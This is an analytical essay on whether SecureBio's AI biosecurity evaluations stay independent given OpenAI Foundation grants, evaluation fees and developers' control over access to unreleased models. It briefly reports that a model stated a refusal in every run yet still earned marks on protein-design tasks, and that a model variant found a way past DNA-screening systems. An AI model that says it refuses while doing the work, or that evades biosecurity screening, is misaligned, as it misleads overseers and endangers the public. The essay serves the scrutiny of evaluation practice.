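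The assessment itself is milder. SecureBio did report this behaviour on its protein-design tasks, including one where the model stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks. But the summary describes the model's refusals in open-ended conversation as "relatively robust", though it says changes in wording could weaken them. It ends by warning that the model might help experts plan something sophisticated.

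SecureBio had ordinary reasons for a cautious tone. The model refused so often on the protein-design tasks that SecureBio had few complete answers to judge, and the team hadn't systematically tried to break the safeguards. OpenAI had also switched off one of the model's safeguards, its biological content filter, for the test. SecureBio's findings therefore don't contradict OpenAI's (2026) statement that it was releasing GPT-5.5 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date".

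The episode is a real but fairly easy test of independence. The AI team published findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI, and the foundation still made the grant. But in the assessment, the team neither called for OpenAI to delay the release nor accused it of misleading anyone. This is also a single favourable case, which the head of the division that received the money chose when explaining why he had taken it. People outside SecureBio can check the published assessment but couldn't know whether the team left anything out.

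### Drift and political cover

Kaufman worries that SecureBio might slowly become more generous in its evaluations without anyone asking. He has the same concern about donations from Anthropic's staff, and he asked readers to point out anything unfairly positive, or unfairly negative if SecureBio overcorrects. He doesn't expect anyone to demand a kinder evaluation, and has promised to object publicly if anyone does, and to resign if necessary.

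A critic replied that Kaufman's resignation wouldn't help much, because SecureBio could replace him with someone who had fewer qualms. The critic also thought a multi-year grant would have given SecureBio more independence than a one-year grant, after which it has to ask for money again. Kaufman answered that SecureBio had requested only one year of funding, and admitted this might have been a strategic mistake.

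Gradual drift is hard to see in any one document. A later assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, presents the work as helping OpenAI to keep releasing safer models. This is a friendly way to write about a company one is evaluating, though SecureBio may well write about every developer in this tone. But the same summary also reports that one variant of the model found a way past certain DNA-screening systems, although a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient.

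A better check would be to remove the names from its assessments of different companies' models and ask outside biologists whether the wording fits the scores. Wording that became softer after August 2026 for OpenAI but not for its competitors would be a sign of drift.

Kaufman's largest concern is that OpenAI might point to the foundation's grant as proof that it takes biological risk seriously, and so face less pressure to make costly changes to its models. This political cover could do harm even if SecureBio's conclusions stayed accurate. He thinks the effect is small, because defending against engineered pathogens still strikes many people as science fiction, and the foundation could have bought better publicity by, for example, paying for local children to visit museums.

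### What a developer can withhold

Losing a foundation grant may be very painful for the recipient, but another donor can in principle replace the money. Access to an unreleased model can come only from its developer, who chooses who gets it and on what terms, so evaluators have a reason to write about developers in a way that keeps them cooperative. Kaufman considers this by far the most worrying incentive in AI evaluation, well ahead of the fees.

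| Source of money | What it could withhold from SecureBio | Separation from the AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grants to the AI team | None, but it doesn't sell AI models |
| OpenAI Foundation | A further grant to Detection | Separate division and restricted money |
| OpenAI | Evaluation fees and early access to models | None, since the AI team deals with it directly |

Access can also be partial. Kaufman, who isn't close to the AI team's work, has the impression that developers often allow only a short test because they want to release quickly, or provide the model with its safeguards on, which prevents evaluators from measuring what it could do without them. SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5. A developer annoyed with an evaluator might give it less time or a more restricted version instead of refusing access outright.

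Kaufman would like governments to require developers to give evaluators access. This would remove much of the developer's power over the evaluator, and official rules could then specify which payments and donations are acceptable. SecureBio's European contract is a small step in that direction, since it is meant to help enforce a law.

SecureBio's funders also have different interests. Coefficient Giving supports this work because it worries about catastrophe, so its funding, if it affects findings at all, probably makes them more alarming. A developer that wants to release a product would prefer reassuring findings. These pressures may not cancel out, because they apply to different claims. The findings that deserve the most caution are reassuring ones about a paying customer's safeguards and alarming ones about open models whose developers aren't customers.

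### Donors with stakes in AI developers

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's 2021 investment round, but that doesn't show what he and Tuna hold in 2026, or whether they or their foundation would receive any profit. If the foundation holds the shares, the couple wouldn't gain personally from a rise in Anthropic's value, but the foundation would have more to give away.

When someone asked Kaufman how much Detection had needed the OpenAI Foundation, he said that refusing only money linked to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. He added that fundraising would have been extremely hard if SecureBio had also refused money linked to other developers. He mainly meant money from Anthropic's staff, but thought that Coefficient Giving should probably count too.

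A stake in Anthropic could in theory give a donor a reason to favour the conclusion that open models are dangerous, since Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Cruz similarly accused large AI companies of using policy against their competitors. But much of Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which released the Llama 2 model that SecureBio's 2023 paper warned about. His investments therefore gave him reasons to favour either conclusion.

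The tie between OpenAI and its foundation is easier to establish. The foundation's endowment is its stake in the company, and the two have almost identical boards. So mostly the same people oversee both the company whose models SecureBio tests and the foundation that will decide whether to fund Detection again.

RAND's ties to developers were through individuals. Cruz wrote in his letter that Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, and that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz's source for Matheny's seat was a year-old Anthropic announcement, so the letter doesn't establish that Matheny still held the seat in September 2024.
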